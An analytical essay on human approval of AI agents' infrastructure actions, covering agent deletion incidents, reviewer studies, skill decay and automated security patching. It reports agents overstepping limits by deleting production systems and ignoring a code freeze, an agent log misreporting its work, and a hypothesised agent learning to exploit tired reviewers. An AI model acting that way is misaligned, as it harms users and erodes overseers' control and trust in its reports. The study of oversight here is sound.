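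Fixed scripts can fail badly too. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the October 2025 outage to two copies of a program that were updating the same DNS addresses, one of them unusually slowly. The slow copy checked at the start that its plan for those addresses was newer than the one in place. Before it applied that plan, the other copy put a much newer one in place, which the slow copy then overwrote. The faster copy's clean-up then deleted the older plan as obsolete, although it was now in use.

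Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours. By then, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had fallen so far behind that its tasks timed out before finishing, and retries kept adding to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several measures before they limited incoming work and restarted selected machines, which cleared the queues.

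Later that morning, automatic health checks began removing working equipment from service because new servers had started before their network settings arrived. Engineers stopped this by turning off the automatic response. The event lasted about 14 and a half hours and disrupted far more customers than any of the AI cases. AWS then disabled the faulty DNS automation worldwide until it could fix it.

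Human approval would probably not have prevented this outage, because a reviewer would have seen what looked like a routine request to delete an old plan. A second check immediately before the slow program wrote its plan would have been more useful. People were needed during the recovery, to work out what to do without a procedure and to switch off automation that was making things worse. A firm could therefore stop approving routine actions and still need engineers who can take over, since even the best agents fail to repair many faults in tests.

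Failures not caused by AI also show how separate a backup needs to be. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund worth $124 billion. The fund had copies in more than one Google region, but these didn't protect it. It kept its data only because it had a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024).

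### What would have stopped the damage

An attentive approver would probably have stopped four of the six AI cases, and tighter permissions would have stopped the same four. Separate backups would have made at least two of the deletions much less harmful, though they wouldn't have prevented any. The table gives a judgement on each case, with the AWS outage for comparison.

| Case | Attentive approver | Tighter permissions | Separate, working backups |
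|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | Probably, if the request made clear that it would delete a live environment | Yes, since Amazon itself blames the role | Unclear, because Amazon hasn't explained the 13 hours |
| Amazon retail | Probably not, unless the approver checked the age of the wiki | Might have limited how far the mistake spread | No reported loss of data |
| PocketOS | Yes, if the command had to wait for approval | Yes, with a token that couldn't delete storage | Would have avoided most of the disruption |
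| Replit | Yes, since Lemkin had forbidden all changes | Yes, by keeping the agent out of production | The data was recoverable anyway |
| Grigorev's website | Probably, if the approver read the list of things to delete | Yes, if the agent couldn't delete the live site | Would have made recovery easier |
| Swedish television series | Unknown | Unknown | Would have saved the finished episodes |
| AWS, October 2025 (no AI agent) | No | No, because the clean-up needed permission to delete plans | Not the main problem, since engineers could restore the addresses |

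An approver at PocketOS would have had to look up the volume to learn that it held production data, because the command identified it only by a string of letters and numbers. But even without looking it up, the approver could have asked why fixing a login problem required deleting any storage.

An approval step also works only if the agent's commands have to pass through it. If PocketOS had relied on a confirmation page on Railway's website, the agent's command would have bypassed it, just as it bypassed the 48-hour delay. A token without permission to delete storage would have blocked the deletion wherever the agent sent the command and however tired the approver was. The restriction would hardly have affected PocketOS's work, because managing web addresses never requires deleting a database. Replit's agent likewise had no need to access production during a code freeze.

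Restricting an agent's permissions helps less when the task involves deletion. Grigorev wanted to remove duplicates, so an agent without permission to delete couldn't have done the job. To protect the live site, someone would have had to mark it as off-limits beforehand or read the list of what the agent was about to remove.

These cases probably make approval look more effective than it is. A deleted database gets into the news, and it is also easy for a reviewer to recognise as a mistake. The problem was harder for Amazon's engineer to recognise, because the advice from the outdated wiki looked plausible enough to follow.

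## Whether human approval catches an agent's mistakes

An attentive reviewer would probably have stopped most of those agents, but reviewers are often inattentive. In the largest test described below, people refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. In other tests, people refused a much higher share, partly because people do better when they can see an action's consequences.

To catch a mistake, a reviewer has to understand the proposed action, see what it will affect, have the time and skill to judge it, and be free to refuse. Each condition can fail separately. An engineer might understand a command to delete a volume, like the one at PocketOS, without knowing what the volume holds. An engineer ten hours into an outage might know both but be too tired to think it through. And a reviewer whose manager complains about every delayed release has little freedom to refuse, even with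 a Deny button.

### How many mistakes reviewers catch

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

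Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with a classifier, an AI model that checks each command, so it had a commercial reason to want people to do worse than the classifier. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than an engineer responsible for a live database. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

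The classifier did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Both posts still recommend human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

Two smaller experiments found that people catch more mistakes. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of errands. Some of the agent's actions went beyond what the participants had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

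| Test | How common the bad requests were | Share of bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding task | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Half of all requests | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt that explains the consequence | Half of all requests | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 requests | 59.6% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how common the bad requests were. People look harder when they have recently found something wrong. Participants in the two smaller studies also had only to review requests, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task. An engineer who approves a good agent's requests all day is in much the same position as those testers, so for routine approvals 13.6% is probably a better guide than 45% or 60%.

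Yan's figure also depends on what counts as a mistake. One of the seven unwanted actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the people who were asked to approve each action, 88% allowed the call, and some of them may have been happy for the agent to make it.

### What reviewers do with a request

Developers are selective about which permission requests they read. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default, though respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

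But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56% would never give an agent full administrator rights. These answers are self-reported, so they probably overstate how careful reviewers are. Still, someone who skims a request to read a file may well look carefully at a request to delete one.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, approval was automatic, often because users wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the request was uninformative, and careful reading doesn't help if a request leaves out what matters. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script can contain any command, and the paper points out that the user approves all of them at once.

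Giving reviewers a full record of an agent's work can overwhelm them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. In one case, the agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to a food order when it had added only two, and the participant believed the log. The researchers then designed a clearer display, which helped people find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. When people missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

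Security analysts had more success with an agent whose evidence was easy to check. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-month study in a university's security operations centre, where analysts decide whether alerts are real intrusions. The researchers built an agent that looks up evidence and drafts a report but can't change any system. It presents its evidence in the format analysts would use themselves, and later versions added screenshots of the lookups. Analysts reused its output in more than 90% of cases, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of their time.

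A high rate of reuse could mean that the reports were good or that the analysts didn't check them carefully. The analysts had instructions to treat the output as support for their own decision, and they could ignore it and investigate by hand. But the rate of reuse doesn't show whether they would notice if the agent dismissed a real intrusion, which is the more dangerous mistake.

### Why supervisors lose the skill they need

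Long before AI agents, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes people worse at supervising it. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. In her account, designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much of the operators' work as possible. Operators keep the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

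Taking over requires skill, which people learn by trying things and seeing what happens, and which fades without practice. It also requires knowing what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly has no such time, is out of practice, and probably faces an unusual fault that needs more skill than normal operation does.

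According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. They also can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them if it works faster and uses more information than they can. If a company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why a supervisor's judgement should override the computer's.

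A company may not notice the problem for years, because its first supervisors learned the work by hand and only their successors will lack that experience. Bainbridge argues that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

Unlike plant operators, on-call engineers don't have to watch a quiet display, because alerts notify them when something goes wrong. The rest of the argument applies to them fairly well. Suppose an engineer has spent two years approving an agent's rollbacks of the payment service. When a rollback fails and the agent has no other fix to propose, the engineer has to diagnose a hard fault after two years without practice on easier ones.

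People can lose track of a system much faster than they lose their skills. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris studied people who did a navigation task with an expert system, an early kind of AI that makes recommendations in a narrow field, and had to continue without it when it failed. Those who understood the current situation less well took longer to decide what to do. How much understanding people lost depended strongly on how much control they had while using the system. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of this loss was the change from actively working on the problem to passively receiving information about it. An engineer who only reads an agent's conclusions may similarly need extra time to take over, which matters most during an outage.

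Reviewers may also accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. The Amazon engineer who followed advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated wiki may be an example. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that experts are prone to this bias too, and that neither training nor instructions prevented it.

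Some of the best evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Gan and Gan describe a study of colonoscopy at several hospitals that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After the hospitals introduced the AI, doctors working without it found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so different patients or less effort could explain some of the fall. But it is relevant here because it measured how well people perform without the machine after getting used to it.

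### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. It claims that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that current agents make this worse. An agent produces plans, explanations and commands faster than its user can follow them. The user wants to finish a task, and approving is the easiest way to keep going. The user also gets less practice at the work and becomes less able to judge it.

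Training agents on human approvals could also create a feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent to get more approvals, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired reviewers accept. Review would then become even weaker, and the approvals even worse as training data.

Gan and Gan's evidence is strongest for the early steps. In interviews they cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence of lasting harm is weaker, and includes people's own reports of mental fatigue and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used AI to write essays. The feedback loop, in which an agent learns to exploit tired reviewers, is a hypothesis, and Gan and Gan give no example of it in a deployed agent. They also note that no existing study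 isolates whether a loss of practice causes the later loss of ability.

The slogan also combines two problems that need different solutions. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from 17% to 5% within one session. They hadn't forgotten what a dangerous command looks like, so a break might have helped. An engineer who no longer knows how to diagnose a database fault needs practice, and a break wouldn't help.

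Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than keeping track of a plan while an agent carries it out. The developers who became less careful over time are some evidence for this, although their agents may also have become more trustworthy.

### When a better checker leaves weaker reviewers

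Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show that a company may have good economic reasons to let its reviewers' skills decline. In the model, a company uses an automated checker and human reviewers, and can pay to keep the reviewers in practice. As the checker improves, skilled reviewers catch fewer additional errors while the checker is working, so the company spends less on practice. It is then badly prepared when the checker fails.

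The table gives their simulation results for two firms that differ only in the quality of the checker. The length of a "period" is arbitrary.

| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |
| Errors missed on average over a long time | 15.0% | 8.8% |

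The firm with the stronger checker is better off on average, so its decision to cut practice is reasonable unless it can't tolerate missing most errors for a while. A bank or a hospital may well be unable to tolerate that.

Promising to retrain people after the checker fails doesn't solve this, because training takes time. Suppose reviewers lose 10% of their ability each month and new training starts to help four months after a failure. Until then, the firm has to rely on the ability it already has. To have enough in the fourth month, after three monthly losses, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 times the ability it needs. The firm would need less spare ability if training were already under way or reviewers got practice during the failure.

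The firm could also tell reviewers to reject more changes when the checker is down. In the simulation, allowing them to reject 20% of sound changes instead of 5% raises initial detection at the firm with the stronger checker from 21.5% to 50.6%. As an emergency measure, this does little harm if most changes can wait.

### Careless approval can still be worth having

Some people conclude from this kind of evidence that firms should stop asking people to approve individual actions. Markus Nispel of Extreme Networks, the company behind the 57% survey, writes in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that approval can become a ritual. He wants people to check outcomes and whether the agent stayed within its limits.

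A careless reviewer can still be worth having when the stakes are high, even though Nispel is right about the ritual. In the earlier example of deleting a $20 million database, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful proposals prevents an expected loss of $2,720 per proposal, at a cost of $520. Even a 5% catch rate would prevent $1,000. Most of the expected loss remains in both cases, so the firm also needs other protections, but dropping approval would leave it worse off. Checking outcomes the next morning couldn't replace approval here, because it wouldn't restore the database.

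Rejection rates also depend on what reviewers are asked to approve. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Many of those plan rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that the same users don't approve everything out of habit.

Human approval adds much less when a good automated check is already in place. In Anthropic's test, the classifier let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those. Adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. For routine commands that have passed such a check, human approval may be close to useless.

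### Ways to improve human review

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 remedies, most of them from research on other kinds of automation. Some make reviewers think before they approve, for instance by asking them to record their own diagnosis before they see the agent's. Others group related actions into one review, track whether reviewers are spending less time on each decision, or give them breaks and move them between tasks. Few of these remedies have been tested on people who supervise agents, and the results so far are mixed.

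Sending people fewer approval requests to reduce fatigue doesn't automatically help them catch more mistakes. In Yan's study, some participants first set a rule (allow, ask or never) for each kind of action. They then received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who had to decide on everything. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so few of the rules settled a decision in advance. For a third group, an AI model screened out eight harmless actions, but people still blocked slightly fewer unwanted actions than those who reviewed all 18. The session was probably too short for fatigue to build up, so fewer requests might help more over a full working day.

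More review can reduce safety if reviewers dismiss real problems. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulated analysts who recognise 90% of real attacks. When they reviewed every alert instead of a small share, the false-alarm rate fell from 12.6% to 0.7%. But the share of attacks detected also fell, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because analysts had more chances to dismiss real attacks.

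Better evidence supports showing reviewers the effect of an action. Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval prompt, each with 20 people.

| What the prompt included | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
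| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In one example from Hossain and colleagues, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but the agent built the file from raw invoices that the user had said not to send. The last version of the prompt explains this connection. Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the benefit of explaining the connection is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that this final step reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

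A similar prompt at PocketOS would have shown that the volume held the live database, but it would also have taken longer to read. At a company with 10,000 requests a day, the extra 17 seconds per request would occupy about six full-time reviewers, so it makes sense to save detailed previews for actions that could do serious damage. Reviewers may also benefit from a fixed procedure. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, found that an explicit structure for investigations makes security analysts measurably more consistent.

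A second reviewer helps most if the two reviewers make different mistakes. Two independent reviewers who each catch half of the harmful proposals would together catch 75%, and two who each catch 13.6% would together catch about 25%. But reviewers who see the same uninformative request will often miss the same things, and each may assume that the other has checked. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend choosing a reviewer who doesn't benefit from the agent's output going through. That reviewer would be freer to refuse than a second reviewer from the same hurried team.

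Bainbridge suggested preserving operators' skills by letting them run the plant by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator. American regulators require something similar. Gan and Gan report that a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter to keep an active licence, and that an airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings every 90 days. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience. A firm could similarly require each engineer to diagnose a few real incidents per quarter without the agent. No one knows how many would be enough, and no drill can cover a fault that nobody has foreseen.

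A firm could plant errors to measure how good its reviewers are, which it can't learn from approval records. The firm occasionally inserts a harmful request that can't run, as Anthropic did, and counts how often reviewers refuse it. If they catch 50 out of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. Gan and Gan would also count how often reviewers reject sound requests, since someone who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

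It is less clear that planted errors make reviewers more careful. They would make bad requests more common, which may keep people alert, but Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially increases its failures. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to decide when a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results in performance reviews. If managers did, reviewers would have a reason to reject anything that looked like a test.

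## Whether people are too slow for security and patching

Even a careful reviewer takes time, and a firm under attack may not have much of it. Some people therefore argue that firms should let software defend them without asking anyone first. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI shortens the time an attacker needs to find a flaw and exploit it.
2. Defenders have to act within that time.
3. People can't act that fast.
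4. So defensive software has to act alone.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, has made much of the case that people are too slow. It warned that attackers could "move at machine speed", according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The NCSC says attackers with AI can already cut the search for targets and flaws from weeks to minutes. Computer Weekly reports that the agency envisages AI agents that find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing a person.

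The argument that people are too slow works well for isolating a computer that an intruder is using, but it is much weaker for installing a patch (a software fix for a security flaw) on a system that many other systems depend on.

### How fast AI can attack

Some of the best evidence for the first step comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had AI models try to break into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it has built so far. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, needed 42.6 hours and $429, and the older GPT-5.6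 Sol failed every time.

Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find, and the NCSC reviewed its design. The models had to form hypotheses about the network, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools. At $168 a run, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 attempts, so attackers could afford to try many firms that wouldn't have been worth a skilled person's time.

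However, the conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching. At a real company, an alarm in the first hour might have left engineers more than half a day to respond. The result is strong evidence that AI can attack cheaply and without help, but it can't show that people would have been too slow, because nobody tried to stop the attack.

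Models are also getting better at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges of this kind and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither solved any in the most difficult category.

Some human intruders were already too fast for an approval step. CrowdStrike, which sells security software, measures how long criminals take to move from the first computer they break into to a second. Its *2025 Global Threat Report* puts the 2024 average at 48 minutes and the fastest case at 51 seconds. An on-call engineer who needs 20 minutes to wake up, log in and read the alert could stop the average intruder but not the fastest.

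### What attackers have done so far

Real attacks have changed more slowly than the test results. In early November, officials still hadn't seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of flaws that software makers were fixing (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, but said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

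This weakens the second step of the argument. If an attacker gets in through a flaw that has been public for a year, the firm had that year to fix it and didn't need to react within minutes. A firm can also work at its own pace to disconnect systems that never needed to be on the internet, which protects against flaws that nobody has found yet.

After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised firms to do this and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Patching that fast is much harder to do safely.

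### Isolating one computer

When security software isolates a computer, it blocks the computer's normal network traffic but usually keeps one connection open so that an analyst can investigate and later reconnect the machine. The interruption may be worth it, because an intruder could reach a server during a half-hour wait for approval.

Microsoft already sells software that responds to attacks without waiting for human approval. According to Microsoft's documentation, a Defender feature called automatic attack disruption first combines warning signs from computers, email and user accounts into a single incident, then identifies which computers and accounts the attacker appears to control. If its confidence is high enough, it acts, for instance by disabling a stolen account or by making other computers that run Defender block traffic from the suspect one. Analysts can see and undo each action,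 and a firm can exempt particular machines or accounts in advance. Defender therefore has more freedom than Microsoft recommends giving Azure SRE Agent for security alerts.

Figures on how often products like this isolate the wrong computer are hard to find, since vendors have more reason to publicise the attacks they stop. The best-known false alarms affected many customers at once. In April 2010, McAfee's antivirus software mistook an essential part of Windows XP for a virus after an update and quarantined it, and computers lost their network connections or kept restarting. In January 2023, a faulty Defender rule deleted program shortcuts from users' computers. Neither case involved an AI agent or shows how often computers are isolated by mistake.

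A firm can still work out how many false alarms it could accept. Let *q* be the chance that an alert is real and *W* the cost of isolating a healthy computer. The cost of delay, *D*, now arises only if the alert is real. Suppose that a reviewer would cost nothing and catch every false alarm, which is generous to approval. Acting at once is still cheaper when

*q* × *D* > (1 − *q*) × *W*.

Suppose a half-hour wait gives a real intruder a 10% chance of reaching a system and doing $1 million of damage, so the expected damage from waiting, *D*, is $100,000. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500, the firm should act at once whenever *q*, the probability that the intruder is real, is above about 0.5%. For a payment database that costs $1 million to isolate wrongly, the threshold is about 91%.

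Isolating a laptop at once can be worthwhile even if few alerts are real, but poor software could still raise too many false alarms. Suppose a firm has 10,000 laptops and one real intrusion a month. If the software wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy laptops each day, it will isolate about 300 of them a month, and only one alert in 301, or about 0.3%, will be real. Waiting for a reviewer would then be cheaper. If the software wrongly flags only 0.01% each day, about one alert in 31 will be real, and acting at once is clearly better.

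This is a good case for granting authority in advance, at least if the software is accurate. People still decide which computers the software may isolate, but they do so before the attack, when they have time to think. An intruder who learned the rule could set off false alarms to make the firm disconnect its own staff, so the firm would also want to cap how many computers the software can isolate in an hour.

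### Patching a central system

A patch changes how a program works, and other programs may depend on the old behaviour. Before installing one on a payment database, engineers have to find out what uses the database, try the patch on a test copy, choose a time when few payments are going through and prepare a way to undo the change. Afterwards, they have to check that payments still work.

In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. An attacker knows at once whether an attack worked and loses little if it fails, whereas defenders often have no clear sign of success and act on the live systems they are protecting. A patch might take down the connection that staff use to work from home. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*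 that Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

That seems too strict for a single laptop. Chismon's post also gives five criteria for judging the risk of automating an action. The table applies them to the two actions.

| Criterion | Isolating one laptop | Patching the payment database |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One computer and its user | Every service that uses the database |
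| Impact of a mistake | An employee can't work until someone reconnects the laptop | Customers can't pay |
| Criticality | Usually low | High |
| Predictability | High, because isolation has much the same effect each time | Lower, because other programs may rely on what the patch changes |
| Reversibility | An analyst can reconnect it in minutes | Undoing the patch may take hours if it changed how the database stores records |

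The NCSC is building a national system of defensive agents, but Chismon says that such agents can't yet be relied on and that making their actions safe is an unsolved problem. He advises firms to start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for human analysts.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large American organisations had outages within a week. US officials ruled out cyberattacks, and much of the public discussion turned to rushed patches for flaws that AI had found. The table draws mainly on *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) and *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026).

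| Organisation | What happened | Stated cause | Evidence of a link to security patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, from 12 November | Its Exchange Online email service was down for nearly a day, affecting 450 million users | Two bugs in the software that runs its network | No direct evidence |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November | Air traffic control lost communications and radar data, and airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights | A problem with a router in Arkansas | No direct evidence |
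| United Airlines, a few days later | Several applications for pilots were offline for 30 minutes, affecting fewer than 150 flights | A technical issue | No direct evidence |
| Apple, the same week | iCloud and Apple Pay had an outage | A technical issue | No direct evidence |
| National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November | Its internal network for classified information went down | A technical problem that officials didn't specify | A senator's spokesperson and anonymous sources |
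| Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase, the same week | Banking services failed, and Chase customers had trouble reaching their money | Patching, according to Bank of America's chief executive | The chief executive, a senator's spokesperson and anonymous sources |

The evidence is strongest for the banks. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Fortune that botched patches were linked to both the banking and NSA outages. Three people familiar with private talks also told The Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had given members of Congress this explanation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). These accounts may not be independent, since Warner's team could have got its information from the same talks.

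*Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that on 24 November the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said publicly that real-time patching prompted by AI was causing the recent banking glitches. Moynihan is in a position to know what happened at Bank of America, but fixing security flaws is a more flattering explanation than most, and no detailed public account yet explains which patch broke which system.

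This explanation fits the other cases less well. One of Microsoft's two bugs had gone undetected for three months, so a patch rushed out that week couldn't have introduced it. The second appeared the day before the outage, which suggests a recent change, but not necessarily a security fix. A router can fail for many reasons unrelated to AI.

Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said authorities believe the disruptions occurred because companies are patching flaws "on much larger scale" than before. Other officials said the outages weren't connected. Both statements could be true of the banks, which might each have broken a different system while under the same pressure to patch. But Clayton's explanation is too general to outweigh the specific causes Microsoft and the FAA gave.

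If patches did cause the bank outages, those outages are evidence against making changes faster without better testing. They don't show that AI agents made the changes, since in the public accounts AI found the flaws and people were under pressure to install the fixes. A firm that had let an agent install the same patches without waiting might have had the same outages sooner.

### More flaws found, more people needed

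The patching workload has grown sharply. According to Stanciuc, Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. Each firm that uses the affected products has to work out what the update might break and decide how quickly to install it.

Bank of America brought in about 1,000 contractors in the second quarter of 2026 to help it keep up with fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos and other AI models had found. *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses* (Faridi, 2026) reports that they joined about 3,000 of the bank's own technical staff. Slashdot's *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the effort added hundreds of millions of dollars to the bank's third-quarter expenses.

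This example counts against the idea that AI will soon shrink infrastructure teams. AI made one stage of the work much faster, which created more work for the people who do the next stage. Similarly, cloud computing made servers easy to order but left developers on call for them.

The increase may be temporary, because the bank is partly working through a backlog of old flaws that AI has only recently found. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, told Forlini that he expects the number of discoveries and patches to peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying problems. That seems plausible for old code. But developers are also using AI to write a lot of new code, which will have its own flaws, and later models may find flaws that today's models miss. AI may also take over more of the repair work, so the bank could need fewer contractors even if the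 number of flaws stays high.

### Whether approval or testing is the bottleneck

Several of the executives Forlini interviewed blamed testing for slow patching, whereas people who want to remove approval assume that approval is the cause. Jeff Collins, chief executive of the IT company WanAware, said that AI finds flaws at machine speed while testing and deployment safeguards "remain stuck at human speed". Steinhauer said that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit flaws that are already known.

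Suppose a bank has 1,000 patches to install, and each needs four hours of testing and five minutes of an approver's time. Testing would take 4,000 hours and approval about 83. Removing approval would save 2% of the work, while halving the testing time would save 49%.

An approval that takes five minutes can still delay a patch for days. If the approver belongs to a committee that meets once a week, a patch that is ready at a random time will wait three and a half days on average. Approval could then be the slowest step by far. The bank could fix this without removing the person by having someone available every day to approve urgent patches. It should measure where its patches wait before deciding which step to cut.

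Approval also depends on testing. Amit Shah, whose company InstaLILY AI sells AI agents, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". A reviewer with so little information can add little except delay, and pressure to hurry probably makes a tired reviewer even less likely to notice a problem. A test report showing, for example, that the patch breaks the refund service would give the reviewer evidence for a decision.

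AI agents could do much of this testing with very little operational authority. An agent can trace which programs use a database, build a test copy, install the patch there and replay a day's payments, all without write access to production. A firm that wants to patch faster can therefore gain a lot from agents before it decides whether to let them install patches in production.

Testing has limits too. A test copy rarely includes every outside supplier, old program and unusual customer, and an agent might not know that an undocumented report depends on the database. An agent may also stop before checking that the patched system is healthy, as many did in *Incident-Arena*. A patch can pass a good test and still fail in production, so the number of systems that receive it at once matters.

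### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and systems failed at hospitals and banks. No AI agent was involved, but the outage is a clear example of the damage a fast automatic change can do without a staged release.

The update was a file of instructions for detecting new attack techniques. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the new instructions required 21 pieces of input, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the software looked for the missing one, it read memory it shouldn't have. Most programs would have stopped without affecting the rest of the computer, but CrowdStrike's software runs in the core of Windows, so the whole computer crashed.

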